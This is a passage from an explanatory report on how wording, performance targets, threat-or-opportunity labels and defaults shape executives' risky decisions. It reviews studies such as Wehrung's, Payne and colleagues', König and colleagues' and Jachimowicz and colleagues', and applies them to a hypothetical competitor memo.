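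Wehrung's study shows that a venture's position above or below break-even affected how much risk these executives would take. Loss wording is supposed to trigger the same attitude to risk. But the study compared different outcomes, such as gaining or losing $60 million, rather than two descriptions of one outcome, so it can't show how much wording alone would influence an oil executive.

The break-even point depended on how the questions were worded. A "net loss of $60 million" meant that the firm would recover none of the money it had already spent. An executive who regarded that money as gone would see this outcome as zero, and selling the share at a "net loss" of $45 million as a gain of $15 million. Wehrung acknowledges that some executives may have read the questions this way, in which case their apparent risk-seeking over losses was risk-seeking over gains. A finance team writing up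 a troubled project could accurately describe it either way.

The sample may also be unrepresentative, because oil exploration may attract people who like risk and firms joined partly through the business contacts of local business-school deans. Wehrung interviewed most of the participants and pointed out cases where a recommendation contradicted the price they had named. Every time, the executive willingly changed one of the two. Executives seem happy to fix inconsistencies they notice in their own answers, but someone who receives only one version of a memo has no second answer to compare.

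### Feelings about the options

Framing problems usually involve nameless programs, but executives often know the person behind a proposal. *The Impact of Affective Reactions on Risky Decision Making in Accounting Contexts* (Moreno, Kida and Smith, 2002) examined how managers choose which long-term investments to fund, known as capital budgeting. When the options aroused no feelings, managers generally avoided risk when choosing between gains and took risks when choosing between losses. When an option did arouse feelings, they tended to accept it if they felt positively about it and reject it if they felt negatively. This led them to take risks with gains and avoid them with losses, the reverse of the usual pattern.

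In the competitor memo, gain wording normally favors Plan A. But an executive who dislikes the manager who would run Plan A may choose Plan B despite the phrase "keeps $20 million." Wording may therefore matter less in companies than in experiments with anonymous options, at least when the executive has strong feelings about one of the plans.

This is hardly a remedy for framing. Moreno and colleagues found that feelings could lead managers to choose options with lower economic value, whereas the two plans in a standard framing problem have the same expected value. Disliking a plan's sponsor can reflect useful knowledge, such as a record of missed deadlines, or an unrelated personal quarrel.

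### How far the tests are from a real approval

The oil executives are the most senior corporate group in these studies, and their responses date from the 1980s. None of the experiments described here focused on chief executives. *The Heuristics and Biases of Top Managers* (Hodgkinson, Burkhard and colleagues, 2023) concludes that most research on top managers concerns overconfidence. An earlier framing experiment by Hodgkinson with senior managers is one of the few exceptions, and it is notable mainly for the remedy it tested.

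The stakes were also hypothetical, since no patient received a treatment because an aid official chose it and no oil firm sold its share of a venture. People might read more carefully when their own bonus or reputation depends on the result, or they might feel the threat of a loss more strongly. A 2019 meta-analysis that Mayiwar cites found no difference between real and hypothetical choices, but it studied how people decide for themselves and for others, so it is only indirect evidence that framing effects would be the same with real stakes.

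The documents were also short; the disease problem was only a few sentences long. A real memo may run to ten pages and describe the same outcome as a gain in the summary and a loss in the appendix, which could weaken the effect of either wording. It could also repeat one wording on every page, which could strengthen the effect. None of these experiments varied the wording of a full-length memo, so they don't show which matters more.

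Publication bias may also make published effects too large. If journals prefer significant results, small studies are published mainly when chance has exaggerated the effect. Mayiwar warns that published effects are often inflated, and Kühberger notes that some meta-analyses of framing did not correct for this bias.

Such inflation probably doesn't explain the aid officials' result, which comes from almost 2,600 people. If 43 points overstates the effect of wording in a business memo, the subject and the one-sided descriptions are more likely causes than chance. The estimate for members of parliament is less certain, with a margin of error from about 25 to 53 points. But even if the disease problem exaggerates the effect of wording, it does so for both politicians and citizens, and their choices shifted by about the same amount.

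## Performance targets as the line between gain and loss

Wehrung asked oil executives to measure gains and losses from break-even. At work, executives usually judge a proposal against a benchmark of their own, such as a budget, a required rate of return or last year's profit. In a 1970 survey of eight companies, one executive said that "risk is the prospect of not meeting the target rate of return." When a later survey asked finance chiefs at Fortune 500 firms to define a risky investment, their most common answer was also about missing a target return. *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior* (Payne, Laughhunn and Crum, 1980) cites both surveys as evidence that managers measure gains and losses from a target. An executive whose target is 10 percent would therefore see a 6 percent return as a loss, even though the project makes money.

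### Where the line comes from

Researchers call the performance that a firm or manager treats as satisfactory an aspiration level. A historical aspiration comes from the firm's own past, and a social aspiration comes from its peers, usually their average. The standard rule for a historical aspiration is

A(t) = aA(t−1) + (1−a)P(t−1)

Here A(t) is this year's aspiration, A(t−1) is last year's and P(t−1) is last year's performance. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to last year's aspiration. Suppose a firm aspired to a profit margin of 7 percent last year and earned 8 percent, and a is 0.6. This year's aspiration is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4 percent. If the firm keeps earning 8 percent, its aspiration closes 40 percent of the remaining gap each year. With an a of 0.9, it would close only 10 percent a year and take about seven years to get halfway, so a high a means that the target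 changes slowly.

Now suppose the firm's competitors average a 10 percent margin, and a memo forecasts 9 percent for the firm. The drafter can accurately describe this as one point better than last year or one point worse than the competition. The choice of comparison could also change which plan looks better. Suppose a steady plan would bring the 9 percent for certain, while a bold plan has an even chance of bringing 8 or 10 percent. The table shows both plans' scores on Tversky and Kahneman's value curve, this time including the loss-aversion multiplier of 2.25.

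| Comparison | Steady plan | Bold plan | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's 8% | Gain of 1 point: 1.00 | No change or a gain of 2 points: 0.92 | Steady |
| Competitors' 10% | Loss of 1 point: −2.25 | Loss of 2 points or no loss: −2.07 | Bold |

The comparison can make a result look like a gain or a loss, as "keeps" and "loses" did in the $60 million memo. But it is harder to object to than those words were, because last year's result and the competitors' average are different facts, and an executive may have good reasons to care more about one of them.

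### Managers on either side of a target

Richard Cyert and James March's *The Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) gives a different reason to expect more risk-taking below a target. As Blettner and colleagues (2023) summarize it, organizations search for solutions when performance falls below their aspirations and stop when it rises above them. Henrich Greve and others later developed this into performance-feedback theory, which covers how firms judge their results and what they change in response. In this account, a shortfall leads managers to consider options they would otherwise have ignored, some of them risky, even if they have no special taste for gambling over losses.

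Payne and colleagues tested how a target affected the choices of 84 managers at European firms, about half of them vice presidents or above. The managers chose between paired gambles with equal average returns, and the experimenters told them that a return of zero was the standard for judging their decisions. The experimenters then added the same sum to every outcome in a pair, or subtracted it. As a hypothetical example of why this might matter, one project could return anything from −$2 million to $2 million and another from −$6 million to $6 million. Adding $3 million to every outcome guarantees a profit on the narrower project but not on the wider one. Subtracting $3 million guarantees a loss on the narrower project, while the wider one could still make money.

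The managers chose one gamble 65 percent of the time when the added sum put all its outcomes above zero, but only 34 percent of the time when the subtraction put them all below zero. A manager who weighs only average return and variance would never switch, because shifting both gambles by the same amount changes neither the difference between their averages nor the spread of either one.

This experiment changed the money at stake as well as its position relative to the target, so it isn't a test of wording. Payne, Laughhunn and Crum came closer in a follow-up, *Further Tests of Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior* (1981), which kept the gambles the same and used instructions to give managers different targets. The results again supported their model, in which people strongly favor an option that is sure to reach the target and avoid one that is sure to miss it.

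### When survival matters more than the target

Managers of a firm far enough below its target may have to worry about bankruptcy. March and Zur Shapira proposed in 1992 that managers shift their attention between an aspiration level and a survival point. Managers who focus on a missed target take risks to reach it, but when they focus on survival, they avoid risks that could bankrupt the firm.

*Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (Laughhunn, Payne and Crum, 1980) reports an earlier experiment that fits this idea, with 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. A typical first question offered a choice between a certain loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. Some groups saw these amounts multiplied by 1,000 or 100,000. Overall, 71 percent of the managers were risk-seeking below the target. One group of 75 also faced choices in which they could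 lose $20 million, and the experimenters warned them that such a loss could bankrupt the firm. In these choices 64 percent were risk-averse, compared with 45 percent in the ordinary ones. The ruinous losses were also at least five times as large as that group's ordinary losses, so their size may explain part of the change.

Later work tested the shift of attention more directly. *Aspirations or survival* reports four randomized experiments. In the first, people who focused on their aspiration were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below it than when they were above it. In *The liability of leading*, Boyle and Shapira studied bets in a tournament of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and found that leaders focused on their aspiration, while the players behind them shifted between aspiration and survival.

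A threat to survival makes caution sensible only if the cautious option keeps the firm alive. In the ruin experiment, managers could keep the firm alive by accepting a certain loss of $10 million instead of risking a $20 million loss. But in the $60 million memo, the firm that would breach its loan terms under Plan A could avoid a breach only by gambling on Plan B.

### Weak effects in company records

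On average, firms that miss their performance targets behave only slightly differently from firms that meet them, which is less than we would expect if targets shaped decisions this strongly. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2019) combined 263 effect sizes from 156 studies of how firms respond to performance above or below their aspirations. The pooled effects ranged from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on factors such as the type of aspiration, the measure of performance, and the firm's age and industry. If these figures are correlations, as is usual in this field, even the largest accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in what firms do. Another version of the analysis found stronger evidence that firms search for solutions than that they change the organization, which makes sense because commissioning a study is easier than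 closing a division.

*Self-Assessment versus Self-Improvement Motives*, a meta-analysis of 99 studies, found that firms' responses to peer comparisons depend on why they chose those peers, for example to judge where they stand or to find something to aim for. A drafter who compares the firm with the industry's leaders instead of its average may therefore change how executives respond, as well as where the line between gain and loss falls.

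Some of the older evidence may be a statistical artifact. In 1980 Edward Bowman noticed that, within many industries, firms with lower average returns also had more variable returns, whereas investors normally expect higher risk to come with higher returns. A popular explanation was that firms below their target gamble to catch up. But *The risk‐return paradox for strategic management* (Henkel, 2009) showed that skewed returns can produce much of this pattern without any gambling. For example, two identical firms might normally earn 10 percent a year but occasionally have a disastrous year. Over five years, one is lucky and earns 10 percent every year, for an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 0. The other has one year at −10 percent, so its average is 6 and its standard deviation is 8. The second firm looks less profitable and more willing to take risks, though the two made the same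 decisions.

Researchers still dispute whether the pattern is an artifact. *Is Bowman's paradox an empirical artifact?* used data on 2,872 firms in four Asian emerging economies and rejected the view that it is only an artifact. Even if the pattern is real, it does not show that the target caused the risk-taking, because an earlier risk may have put the firm below target. Researchers also usually have to guess which target a firm uses, and if they guess wrong, they will underestimate the target's effect. In a sample of American companies, *Shifts of Reference Points for Framing of Strategic Decisions* found that at least a minority of firms had moved to reference levels of their own. The weak averages are therefore compatible with strong effects on some decisions, but they give no reason to expect an executive to approve a risky plan merely because the firm is behind its peers.

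### The worst case and the size of the check

Executives also look at features of a proposal that have little to do with a target. Christoffersen, Holzmeister and Plenborg (2023), in *What Is Risk to Managers?*, showed 4,287 executives of small and medium-sized Danish firms a hypothetical investment scaled to their own company. The executives saw the probability, profit or loss, and yearly return for a worst, a base and a best case. In one example, an investment of 13 million kroner had a 10 percent chance of losing 3.9 million, a 70 percent chance of gaining 4.3 million and a 20 percent chance of gaining 21 million. They rated how risky and how attractive the investment was on separate scales from 1 to 7.

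The experimenters drew the numbers at random, so they could see which ones affected the ratings. Investment size had the largest effect on perceived risk. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the amount raised the rating by 0.17 standard deviations. A more likely worst case raised it by 0.14, and a milder worst case lowered it by 0.08. The returns in the base and best cases had no clear effect. The executives also did not seem to multiply the worst case's probability by its size, as an expected-loss calculation would require.

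In this experiment the worst case was always a loss and the other two cases were always gains, so the results fit the idea that managers see risk as returns below break-even. But Christoffersen and colleagues did not vary the target, and executives might have seen the same base case as risky too if the memo had compared it with a 10 percent target. The results also suggest that making a plan seem riskier doesn't necessarily get it rejected. Executives rated larger investments as riskier but not less attractive, and attractiveness depended on the returns in all three cases. The project's features and the firm's size together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in risk ratings and 3 percent in attractiveness. Most of the disagreement between executives came from other factors, including their own willingness to take risks.

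### Managers who ignored the line they were given

A drafter can include a comparison, but the executive may not use it. In *Characterizing Risk Attitudes of Industrial Managers*, Harrison, Moritz and Pibernik (2010) gave 130 managers from 12 industrial companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland 30 choices between pairs of lotteries. Each manager started with €40, and every lottery outcome was a loss of €0 to €40 from that sum. Most participants played for real money, and a die roll determined which choice paid out.

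If the managers had accepted this description, their reference point would have been €40 and every lottery would have been about losses. Harrison and colleagues tried different reference points in a prospect-theory model to see which best predicted the choices. The best fit was €13, both for purchasing managers and for those in other departments. They concluded that the managers had come expecting to earn a certain amount, and treated a payout above €13 as a gain even though the questionnaire called it a loss.

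The evidence is only suggestive. Nobody asked the managers what they expected to earn, and the average participant earned €31, so €13 would have been a pessimistic guess. No group saw the same lotteries presented as gains, so the experiment cannot show that wording had no effect. The managers also seemed cautious below €13 and slightly risk-seeking above it, the reverse of what prospect theory predicts and of what Laughhunn and colleagues found below a target. Still, a researcher who assumed the €40 reference point would have misdescribed these managers.

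People may also change their reference point during a series of decisions. In *Aspirations as reference points*, 172 people stated a personal aspiration and then made six risky decisions. They mainly used their aspiration as the reference point in the early decisions and their starting wealth in the later ones.

### When a memo can move the line

Payne and colleagues shifted managers' reference points through instructions, while the €40 starting sum apparently did little to set a reference point for the managers in Harrison's experiment. A likely reason is that the managers in Payne's studies had a target to meet. In the 1980 experiment, the instructions even set zero as the standard for judging decisions. Nobody was going to judge Harrison's managers by whether they kept their €40. If this explanation is right, a comparison in a memo will influence an executive mainly when it matches a standard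 the executive is already held to, or when there is no such standard.

A drafter therefore has the most freedom to present a forecast as a gain or a loss when the product or market is new, because the firm has no history and no agreed peers. The drafter also has some freedom when an executive follows several yardsticks that disagree, as with the 9 percent forecast, but only if the forecast falls between them. At 12 percent the firm would beat both last year and its competitors, and at 6 percent it would trail both, so switching the comparison would change only the size of the gain or loss.

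Budgets, bonus thresholds, loan terms and profit forecasts announced to investors are much harder for a memo to displace as reference points. The executive knows these numbers before opening the memo and will notice if they are missing. They aren't neutral, since managers may push for ambitious targets to win resources or for modest ones that are easy to meet. Suppose the executive choosing between the steady and the bold plan gets a bonus only if the margin reaches 9.5 percent, which the steady plan is certain to miss and the bold plan has an even chance of reaching. The executive then has a reason to approve the bold plan whether the memo compares the forecast with last year's 8 percent or the competitors' 10.

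## Calling an issue a threat or an opportunity

A drafter can characterize the whole situation before describing any plan. The competitor memo could be titled "Responding to a competitive threat" or "An opportunity to strengthen our market position", with the same plans and figures under either title. In 1987, Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson proposed that managers see a strategic issue as a threat when it seems negative, likely to bring a loss and hard to control, and as an opportunity when it seems positive, likely to bring a gain and largely within their control.

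A threat label therefore suggests a lack of control as well as a loss. An executive who reads "Plan A loses $40 million" learns that profit will fall below today's level, but not whether the firm can do anything about the competitor. Loss and lack of control can also occur separately. Closing an unprofitable factory might cost $5 million, yet few managers would call the closure a threat, since they decide whether and when it happens. A court ruling might bring the firm a $5 million gain that it can do nothing to secure.

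Dutton and Jackson drew on research showing that people who put a thing in a category tend to assume it has the category's other features. An executive who reads "threat" may assume that the competitor is largely beyond the firm's control, even if the memo contains no such claim. "Keeps" and "loses" both accurately describe the same $60 million, but "threat" may give the false impression that the firm has little control.

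### How managers recognize a threat

In *Discerning Threats and Opportunities* (1988), Jackson and Dutton followed up their proposal with two studies of managers. In one, they identified the characteristics that managers associate with the words "threat" and "opportunity". In the other, they showed experimentally that an issue's characteristics affect which of the two managers see in it. Managers were more sensitive to signs of a threat than to signs of an opportunity. An executive may therefore see a threat in a memo with mixed facts even if the drafter has avoided the word.

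*Structuring Strategic Problems* (Gooding, 1989) studied 180 managers at 98 auto-supplier firms and linked the data available to them with whether they saw a problem in terms of opportunity, threat, strength or weakness. A drafter who chooses which market figures to put on the first page may therefore influence the label executives choose for themselves.

Managers can also see a threat and an opportunity in the same event. An executive may see a new competitor as a threat, for example, and still see a chance to win customers from it. *Storm Clouds and Silver Linings* examined 126 real estate brokers who faced new kinds of rivals, such as discount brokers. The results broadly supported the idea that the influence of a perceived opportunity depends on a manager's experience with risk, while the influence of a perceived threat depends on how urgent the situation seems.

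### More risk or more of the same

Prospect theory, in which people take more risks to avoid losses than to secure gains, implies that a threat should make executives bolder. A well-known theory in management research seems to imply the opposite. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that individuals, groups and organizations become more rigid under threat. They pay attention to less information and get it through fewer channels. Control shifts to fewer people higher in the hierarchy, and people fall back on responses they have learned well.

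Staw and colleagues based this argument on a review of earlier research, including experiments on stress, rather than on new data. They recognized that rigidity can help as well as harm. If a competitor cuts prices as earlier competitors did, the firm's usual response may work, and centralizing control may speed it up. The same response could fail against a competitor that gives the product away and earns money from advertising.

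Prospect theory and threat-rigidity theory make opposite predictions only when the familiar option is also the safe one. Prospect theory concerns risk, while threat-rigidity concerns familiarity, and a familiar response can be risky. For example, a firm that has always answered new competitors with a price war may start another one under threat, which would be both rigid and a gamble.

They may also apply to threats of different severity. Amabile and Conti (1999) describe threat-rigidity as a response to outside events that people expect to harm their vital interests. Possible bankruptcy would qualify, but a missed profit target may not. This fits the experiment by Laughhunn and colleagues in which managers took risks with ordinary losses but became cautious when a loss could ruin the firm. Still, *Old Habits Die Hard*, a 2025 review of threat-rigidity research by DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues,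 concludes that researchers still need to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions.

### Newspapers, booksellers and phone companies

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of how newspapers responded to digital media suggested how both theories could be right. Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change what an organization spends money on, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses that money. Seeing digital media as a threat led the newspapers to spend more on it but made their routines more rigid. A newspaper might, for example, pay for a large website and then fill it with articles from its print edition.

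Gilbert concluded that managers would commit the money if, and only if, they perceived a threat. A company could avoid the rigid routines by putting the new business in a separate unit, whose managers could treat it as an opportunity. Gilbert's case study of one newspaper organization, *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit* (2006), suggests that a company can hold both views at once if different units hold them.

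The theory held only partly when tested in other industries. König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, replicated the study with companies in book retailing and telecommunications. The cases came from German bookselling and European mobile telephony, according to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of the research by the business school ESCP. A single scale from threat to opportunity could not explain what these companies did, so König and colleagues split it into whether managers expected a gain or a loss and how much control they felt they had.

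Expecting an imminent loss loosened budgets only when managers felt a moderate amount of control. A plausible reason is that managers who feel helpless see spending as pointless, while those who feel fully in charge see it as unnecessary. Contrary to Gilbert's conclusion, expecting a gain could also loosen budgets, at least when managers thought the change was especially important and felt strongly that they could control it. When managers expected a loss and felt little control, budgets could become more rigid, which made routines more rigid.

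Separate units helped in these industries too, but König and colleagues explain this differently. In their account, people in a separate unit developed their own identity, which led them to see gains and feel in control. If company structure shapes perception in this way, a memo that merely calls the new business an opportunity may do little for people who still work in the old one.

The companies in these case comparisons differed in many ways besides how their managers saw the change. König and colleagues also developed the revised theory from the cases, so it needs testing on other firms. But the theory explains why earlier studies could disagree. Researchers who recorded only whether managers saw a "threat" would have grouped those who felt some control with those who felt almost none.

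### Experiments with threats and opportunities

Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2023), researchers at the nonprofit Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM), ran three experiments with 400 participants each, reported in *How the Past and the Present Shape Decisions for the Future*. One tested members of the general public, another tested people with some management experience, and the third tested US-based top managers. The top managers were executives, or people who reported directly to them, at companies in the Forbes 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies.

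Participants decided whether a company should innovate. In the opportunity version, innovating could bring a high payoff or nothing, while staying with the current business brought a safe, medium payoff. The threat version used the same numbers as losses. The choices also affected participants' own earnings.

In *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty* (2024), Zürn, Buder and Unfried used stories about six businesses instead of this single gamble. Each participant read three stories in which the business faced a threat and three in which it faced an opportunity, assigned at random. In one of the two experiments, participants also rated how much they would regret a failed innovation before each choice.

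*Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* (2025) describes an experiment in which Scandinavian managers chose how many changes to make to their firm's business model when facing possible gains or losses.

| Participants | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General public, single gamble | 400 | Slightly more innovation under threat |
| Top managers, single gamble | 400 | Much less innovation under threat |
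| US public, six stories | 150 | Innovated in 65% of threats and 72% of opportunities |
| US public, six stories, asked about regret first | 149 | Innovated in 58% of threats and 77% of opportunities |
| Scandinavian managers | 95 | Average of 3.45 changes with losses and 4.76 with gains |

NIM's project page *How Do Risk Perception and Past Experience Shape Innovation* reports that the public already clearly preferred innovation and preferred it slightly more in response to the gamble. That increase fits prospect theory. The top managers' reluctance fits threat-rigidity, and it grew if the company's last innovation had failed.

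The top managers' choices also seem to conflict with those of Wehrung's oil executives, most of whom took risks or were neutral when they faced losses. But the oil executives could avoid the risk only by selling a share they already owned, whereas taking the risk in the NIM experiment meant abandoning the current business. Executives in both studies may have preferred to keep what they had. Differences in industry, decade and method could also explain the contrast, and only an experiment that varied risk and familiarity separately could settle the question.

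The Scandinavian result is much weaker evidence for rigidity. In the mildest gain scenario, doing nothing guaranteed a gain of 50 units, while making changes had an expected gain of 80. In the most severe loss scenario, doing nothing guaranteed a loss of 50, while making changes had an expected loss of 125. Managers who made fewer changes in the loss scenario avoided a larger expected loss, which would be sensible for anyone who wasn't seeking risk. The article also cites a 2010 survey of Norwegian firms, conducted after the financial crisis, which found instead that firms were more likely to adapt their business models under threat.

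Members of the public favored innovation more under threat in the gamble but less in the stories. One likely reason is that the gamble paired a certain loss with a risky alternative. In the stories, not innovating was uncertain too, because nobody could be sure how much damage the event would do. Participants judged innovation to be the more uncertain choice in 74 percent of opportunities and 66 percent of threats. Zürn and colleagues suggest that people who seek risk under threat may therefore not do so by innovating. This can explain only part of the result, since participants still judged innovation the more uncertain choice in most threats.

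Expected regret explains even less of the effect. People expected to regret a failed innovation more when facing a threat than an opportunity, and those who expected more regret innovated less. However, adjusting for regret reduced the estimated effect of a threat by only about 3 percent, from 0.926 to 0.901. The effect was larger in the experiment that asked about regret (19 percentage points, compared with 7), perhaps because the question drew attention to failure. A memo with a long section on what could go wrong might do the same.

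### Separating threat from loss

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the word "threat". In the NIM gamble, the threat version brought losses and the opportunity version brought gains, so participants were responding to different outcomes as well as different descriptions. The six stories also described different events. To isolate the label, an experimenter would have to give executives the same plans and figures and change only the word. A separate test of control would need memos that state the same loss but differ in how much the firm can do about it.

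*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001), a survey study by Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, measured loss, which matters in prospect theory, separately from reduced control, which matters in threat-rigidity. Threats had the effects that earlier work had predicted, but opportunities did not. Threats that reduced an organization's control were associated with more changes within the organization, rather than in its dealings with the market.

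Executives may also be unsure which interpretation is right. George and coauthors (2006) argue that decision-makers then start several unconnected responses to cover both. A firm might cut costs in case the competitor is a threat and fund a new product in case it is an opportunity. An experiment that offers only a choice between two plans would miss this behavior.

### The $60 million memo as a threat

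If the drafter titles the competitor memo "Responding to a competitive threat", prospect theory implies that Plan B, the gamble, should become more attractive, because the title encourages the executive to measure lost profit against today's level. Threat-rigidity theory implies that the title should favor whichever plan is more familiar, but the memo's figures don't show which one that is.

The theories disagree if Plan A is a discount for long-standing customers, which the firm has used against earlier rivals, and Plan B is a new subscription service. But both favor Plan B if Plan A is an unfamiliar licensing deal with a guaranteed fee and Plan B is a price war like those the firm has fought before.

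| Theory | If Plan A is the familiar plan | If Plan B is the familiar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | Plan B gains support | Plan B gains support |
| Threat-rigidity | Plan A gains support | Plan B gains support |

Even a drafter who knew the firm's history would have to guess how much control the executive feels. If König and colleagues are right, an executive who thinks the firm can partly hold off the competitor may respond to the threat by funding a new plan, while one who feels helpless may fund nothing new. The effect of the title might therefore change if the memo also says "we can match their price within a month". The wording of the plans might also change it, since saying that Plan A "keeps $20 million" describes as a gain an outcome that the title presents as part of a loss.

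Advice to managers is also unsettled. IESE Insight, a business school publication, recommends that leaders present a new business model as an opportunity, and cites the chief executive of Barnes & Noble, who did so for years. One company's experience can't show what effect the framing had. ESCP's digest recommends either loss or gain framing, as long as managers also consider people's sense of control.

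The experiment with top managers gives some reason to avoid the word "threat" when drafting a new and risky plan for approval, but it is only one experiment, and it changed the payoffs along with the description. A threat label could also help get a plan approved but lead to poor execution, as at the newspapers Gilbert studied. The executive might approve the subscription service, then assign it to the existing sales team with the existing price list and approval rules.

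## Defaults, status quo bias and corporate budgets

A default such as "Plan A proceeds unless you object" takes effect even if nobody opens the memo, whereas describing a plan in terms of gains or labeling an issue a threat can influence only someone who reads it.

### What counts as status quo bias

People often confuse "default", "status quo" and "inertia". Suppose a firm's contract with its payroll software supplier ends in December. The status quo is the current arrangement, here the present supplier. The default is what happens if the firm does nothing, and that depends on the contract. The firm keeps its supplier if the contract renews automatically, but has no payroll software if it lapses. A default can also bring about a change, as in "Plan A proceeds unless you object".

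Suppose a rival supplier would save the firm $300,000 over three years. If moving the data and retraining staff would cost $400,000, the firm should stay with its current supplier because switching would cost more than it saves. If the move would cost only $50,000 and the executive still renews, the reason may be status quo bias, a stronger preference for the current arrangement than its merits and the costs of change explain. But the executive may be thinking of a risk that the spreadsheet omits, such as the chance that 2,000 people would get their January pay late.

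The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias in 1988 and studied it with questionnaires meant to remove the real costs of switching. In one problem, students imagined inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle and chose among several investments, including government bonds and shares in a fairly risky company. Some read that the inheritance came as cash, while others read that much of it was already in one of the investments and that the taxes and commissions on moving it would be insignificant. Compared with students who inherited cash, students tended to choose an investment more often when the money was already in it and less often when the money was in a different one.

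Because those costs are removed, this is better evidence of bias than the attachment of members of parliament to existing economic policy. A student could still have a sensible motive, such as supposing that the great-uncle had picked the shares for a reason.

### Three routes from default to decision

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe three ways a default can work. The simplest is effort, since rejecting the default takes more work than accepting it. The second is endorsement, in which the reader takes the default as advice from whoever set it. The third is endowment, in which the reader treats the default as something the firm already has, so giving it up feels like a loss.

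Endowment can change the arithmetic of the $60 million memo considerably. An executive who regards Plan A as settled may count its $20 million as already safe. Plan B then looks like a one-in-three chance of gaining another $40 million and a two-in-three chance of losing the $20 million. On Tversky and Kahneman's value curve, with the loss-aversion multiplier included, switching to Plan B scores

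1/3 × 40^0.88 − 2/3 × 2.25 × 20^0.88 ≈ 8.6 − 20.9 = −12.4

while staying with Plan A scores zero. Loss aversion does most of the work here, although it played no part in the switch from "keeps" to "loses". Under plain gain wording, a reader with these values would prefer Plan B once its chance of success passed about 38 percent. With Plan A as the starting point, that chance would have to pass 55 percent.

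In practice, it is hard to tell why an executive accepted a default. One who lets Plan A through may have been busy, may have trusted the drafter or may have begun to think of the $20 million as the firm's own, and the approval looks the same in each case. The reason matters to anyone trying to weaken the default, because a one-click "reject" button would reduce the effort of rejecting the plan but would not correct misplaced trust in the drafter.

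### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. Each set compared an opt-out version, in which an option takes effect unless the person declines it, with an opt-in version, in which the person has to ask for it. On average, opt-out raised uptake by d = 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), close to the Many Labs estimate of 0.60 for gain and loss wording in the disease problem. In the 38 sets with a yes-or-no choice, uptake was on average 27 percentage points higher under opt-out.

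A single dataset supplied 41,952 of the 73,675 people, so the evidence is less solid than the total makes it look. The results also vary greatly. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten showed no significant effect and two were significantly negative, meaning that fewer people ended up with an option when it was the default. Chance differences between samples account for only about 2 percent of the variation. Someone planning a new default therefore can't assume that its effect will be close to the average.

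To see which routes mattered, Jachimowicz and colleagues trained two people to rate how strongly each study's design would trigger effort, endorsement and endowment. Effects were about 0.32 larger for each point a design scored on endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2. Designs that triggered endowment had effects about 0.31 larger than those that didn't, although this result became marginal in a stricter analysis. Effort made no detectable difference.

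Effort may still matter, because the raters were guessing at what other people were thinking, and few of the experiments made it hard to opt out. Real institutions sometimes make it harder. Chile once let people decline to be organ donors by checking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement. These studies hardly cover the situation of an executive who can reject a default only by calling a meeting.

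### Publication bias and a large replication

Jachimowicz and colleagues checked whether publication bias had inflated their average and found signs of the opposite. Their method suggested that eight studies with unusually large effects were missing, and adding estimates for them raised the average to 0.80. They suspect that researchers don't report further successes because the effect is already widely accepted. But such methods are unreliable when results vary as much as these do, and a related test they used is known to mislead in that situation.

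Other evidence suggests that published effects are too large. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) cites DellaVigna and Linos, who found larger effects in published studies of "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented, including defaults) than in those run by nudge units in the United States. Chandrashekar and colleagues then repeated two classic default experiments with 1,920 Americans recruited online.

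In one of the studies, participants imagine moving to a new state and filling out a form about organ donation. The table shows how many agreed to be donors in Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's 2003 original and in the replication.

| Study | Donor by default | No default | Non-donor by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2003) | 82% | 79% | 42% |
| Replication (2023) | 73.5% | 69.7% | 62.5% |

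The difference between the two defaults fell from 40 points to 11, or from a d of about 0.86 to about 0.24 using the meta-analysis's conversion. The effect is real, but in this well-known case it is about a quarter of its original size.

The share of people who agreed to be donors was only 3 or 4 points higher when they were donors by default than when they had to choose (the middle column), and in the replication chance could explain the difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues compared opt-out with opt-in and left out comparisons with a forced choice, so their 27 points are the difference between two opposite defaults. If an executive already has to tick either Plan A or Plan B, pre-ticking Plan A may add much less than that. The 27 points are more relevant to replacing "Plan A needs your approval" with "Plan A proceeds unless you object".

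The other experiment asked people whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys. The 2002 original, with 235 participants, had found a clear default effect. The replication found none, with 60.5 percent agreeing under opt-out and 61.1 percent under opt-in. The wording of the option had a large effect, as 91.7 percent consented when it read "Notify me about more health surveys", compared with 28.9 percent when it began "Do NOT notify me".

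Chandrashekar and colleagues regard this as framing, but many participants may have overlooked the "NOT". A question just above the option asked whether they would be interested in more surveys, and people who earn money from surveys would naturally click "Yes". A third test offered information about organ donation, which fewer people wanted. The negative wording produced more consent in this test (64.6 percent against 24.9), as it would if most people clicked "No" without noticing that the option was negative. The test also found a default effect, with 50.2 percent consenting under opt-out and 37.3 percent under opt-in, although the paper's abstract counts it as a failure. Board members voting on a motion "not to discontinue" a program could misread it in a similar way.

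### Deadlines

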